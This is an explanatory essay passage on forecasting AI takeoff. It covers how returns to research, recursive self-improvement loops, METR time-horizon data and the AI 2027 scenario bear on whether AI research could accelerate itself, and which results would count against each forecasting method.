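Forecasters have built causal models of this feedback, including Davidson's compute-centric framework, a 2023 version of Cotra's model. He measured takeoff as the time from AI that could do 20% of the economy's mental work to AI that could do all of it, and his median estimate was about three years. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Davidson, in work for the research organisation Forethought, asked whether better software alone could cause an intelligence explosion if the number of computers stayed the same.

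The answer depends largely on how many times software efficiency doubles when researchers double the total amount of research they have done. Researchers often call this number *r*. Suppose AI does all of the research on a fixed stock of computers, and software that is twice as efficient allows twice as much research per month. Then three cases are possible:

- **If *r* is 0.5**, each doubling of efficiency takes four times as much research as the one before. The AI works only twice as fast, so each doubling takes twice as long.
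- **If *r* is 1**, each doubling takes twice as much research, which exactly offsets the extra speed.
- **If *r* is 2**, each doubling takes only 1.4 times as much research, so it takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before.

If the first doubling takes a year, the next ones take the following numbers of months.

| *r* | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Time to become 16 times as efficient |
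|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 | 15 years |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 4 years |
| 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 2 years and 7 months |

If *r* stayed at 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. In reality *r* would fall as software approached the best possible, so its starting value doesn't show how long the acceleration would last. The same is true of the starting value of *k* in Yudkowsky's 2013 reactor example.

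The example exaggerates the present feedback, because AI doesn't yet do all the research. People choose what to try, and experiments need their own computing power. A model for 2026 therefore also needs an estimate of how much extra research better software produces.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate both numbers in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They asked whether AI progress could reach a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning one that would continue even if the number of researchers and computers stopped growing. They started from a standard model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, then added a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms.

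The loop sustains itself if the product of three numbers is above 1.

1. **The return to research.** This is *r*. If progress has been steady, one can estimate it by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues took both to be roughly threefold a year, which gives ln 3/ln 3 = 1.
2. **The effect of algorithms on capability.** Multiplying efficiency by 2.7 (the number *e*) adds about 6.5 points to Epoch's index, so doubling it adds about 4.5 points. This estimate assumes that better algorithms help as much as more computation does.
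3. **The effect of capability on research.** This is how much research productivity rises with each point on the index, and it is the hardest to measure.

The product is above 1 only if each point on the index raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues used engineers' reports of how much AI helps them to estimate a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. The product is then 1 × 6.5 × 0.09, or about 0.6. Doubling the efficiency of the algorithms would raise research productivity by about half, but the next doubling would require twice as much research, so it would take about a third longer with people and computers held fixed.

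They concluded that the loop was not yet self-sustaining, but they found evidence that the 9% had been rising and did not rule out the loop crossing the threshold soon. This is consistent with METR's finding at Anthropic. AI can speed up a company's progress while the loop is below 1, especially while the company keeps adding computers, but the speed-up would fade if everything else stopped growing.

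The estimate depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving, and researchers disagree about that rate. In the next table, research effort still grows threefold a year, and only the rate for algorithms changes.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | *r* | Required rise in research productivity per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (computation needed to match GPT-2, 2019 to 2026) | 0.85 | 18% |
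| 3 times (initial training only) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times (one estimate for all stages of training) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times (a 2026 estimate for all stages) | 2.1 | 7% |

In the last row, a return of 9% would be enough. But that row is hard to reconcile with the index. Training computation has grown four- or fivefold a year. If algorithms added a tenfold gain, and each factor of *e* was worth 6.5 points, the index should have risen by 24 or 25 points a year instead of 14. A threefold gain from algorithms would give 16 to 18 points, which is closer. So either the tenfold estimate or the 6.5 is probably too high, and using both would overstate the strength of the loop.

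Research effort is equally uncertain. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, *r* is lower, unless progress has sped up as much. No company publishes the share of its research budget that it spends on running AI agents, so Cunningham and colleagues had to assume that this share was still small.

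Cunningham and colleagues' model combines the approaches of Hanson and Yudkowsky. Growth economists have tested its basic equation on many industries, from farming to semiconductors, and found that steady progress requires more and more research, which is the sort of evidence Hanson wanted. The feedback loop through AI comes from Yudkowsky, whom they credit with popularising the term "recursive self-improvement". But their estimate of *r* comes from a period when people did nearly all of the research, and they assumed that research done by AI would have the same returns. Yudkowsky warns against this kind of step with his level-crossing test, so the model still depends on extending an old pattern, even though it is causal.

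Cunningham and colleagues also describe how a loop could start and then stall. Suppose two processes each use half of the computation needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total to 55% of what it was. Even if it needed no computation at all, the other process would still use 50%, so training could never become more than twice as efficient. Progress would look explosive for a while and then stop until AI could improve the other process. METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further progress in the next year, but it was not confident, and its view of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

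### Tests and real work

The index and the time horizons both rely mainly on tasks with answers that a computer or a grader can check. Naam compared them with data from OpenAI and Google on AI agents used inside the companies. He estimated that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extending METR's chart would give horizons 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

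Part of this gap comes from how METR measures time. It counts the hours a generally skilled programmer would need, and an expert who already knows the field may be up to ten times faster. Dividing by ten would reduce Naam's gaps to about threefold and fourfold. Naam had also adjusted OpenAI's figure upward to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools. He also claims that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. This claim is more interesting because no constant correction for expertise would explain the slower growth.

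OpenAI's success rate on two- to four-hour tasks doubled between March and October, so performance on real work has improved. But agents can learn to complete much longer tasks half the time while remaining unreliable on short ones. Reliability on short tasks matters more to a company that wants to stop checking their work.

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added tests that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. In the other, the systems did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, said he was not surprised that models fall short on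 open-ended tasks.

Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which affect the wider economy. Narrow capabilities could improve in a self-sustaining loop without the economy accelerating. AI would then become much better at programming and mathematics, where it can check its own answers, but perhaps not at choosing research directions or running a business. Yudkowsky expected human-like abilities to arrive together, so a long period of purely narrow acceleration would be evidence against his view. The loop could still spread to other abilities later, particularly if it helped AI find better ways to learn from slow or unclear feedback.

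The same forecast can look too slow or too fast depending on the measure. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research. thezvi considers METR's twofold speed-up to be several months ahead of that scenario. Naam estimates that the scenario's task lengths for late 2026 are more than 100 times the length of tasks AI manages in real research work. Both comparisons can be right because the scenario covers how fast companies progress as well as what their agents can do alone.

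The project updated its forecasts in April 2026. "Q1 2026 Timelines Update", by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and a colleague, uses a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months for time horizons. Their model of research automation is detailed enough that a METR researcher has published a simplified version, as METR (2026) mentions in a progress report. But the model starts from time horizons, and its detail won't help much if they don't measure the ability to do research.

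### What would count against each method

Each forecasting method could be wrong about the next few years, and its supporters can say now which results they would accept as evidence against it.

| Way of forecasting | What it implies | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the index | About 14 to 16 points a year at the frontier | Two years at double that rate, without faster growth in computation |
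| Yudkowsky's loose causal reasoning | Progress speeds up as AI takes over research | AI leads most of the research at several companies, but progress stays at the old rate |
| Estimating the feedback loop | With other inputs fixed, acceleration lasts only if the product is above 1 | Progress keeps accelerating while careful estimates stay well below 1, or slows while they stay well above it |
| Hanson's comparison with earlier technologies | Rivals catch up, and gains spread | One company improves twice as fast as its rivals for years |

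The index is the easiest of these to check, but also the easiest to defend after a failed forecast. When progress sped up in 2024, people who extended the trend drew a steeper line. If they do that every time the pace changes, no result can count against them, so they should fix the slope and the period in advance. Thezvi reports that Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours made this sort of forecast when he extended Anthropic's figures on research and concluded that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027. If Claude reaches that point and Anthropic's index still rises no faster than it did in 2026, the people who expect a strong feedback loop will have to explain why.

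They might answer that experiments had become the bottleneck, or that the ratings of who "led" the research were too generous. Either could be true, but if forecasters add a bottleneck to their causal model after every failed prediction, the model becomes as hard to refute as a trend line they keep redrawing. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish data that would prevent this, including how much they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI agents. They also suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. A company could answer without revealing how it trains its models, and the answers would show whether experiments were already holding the research back.
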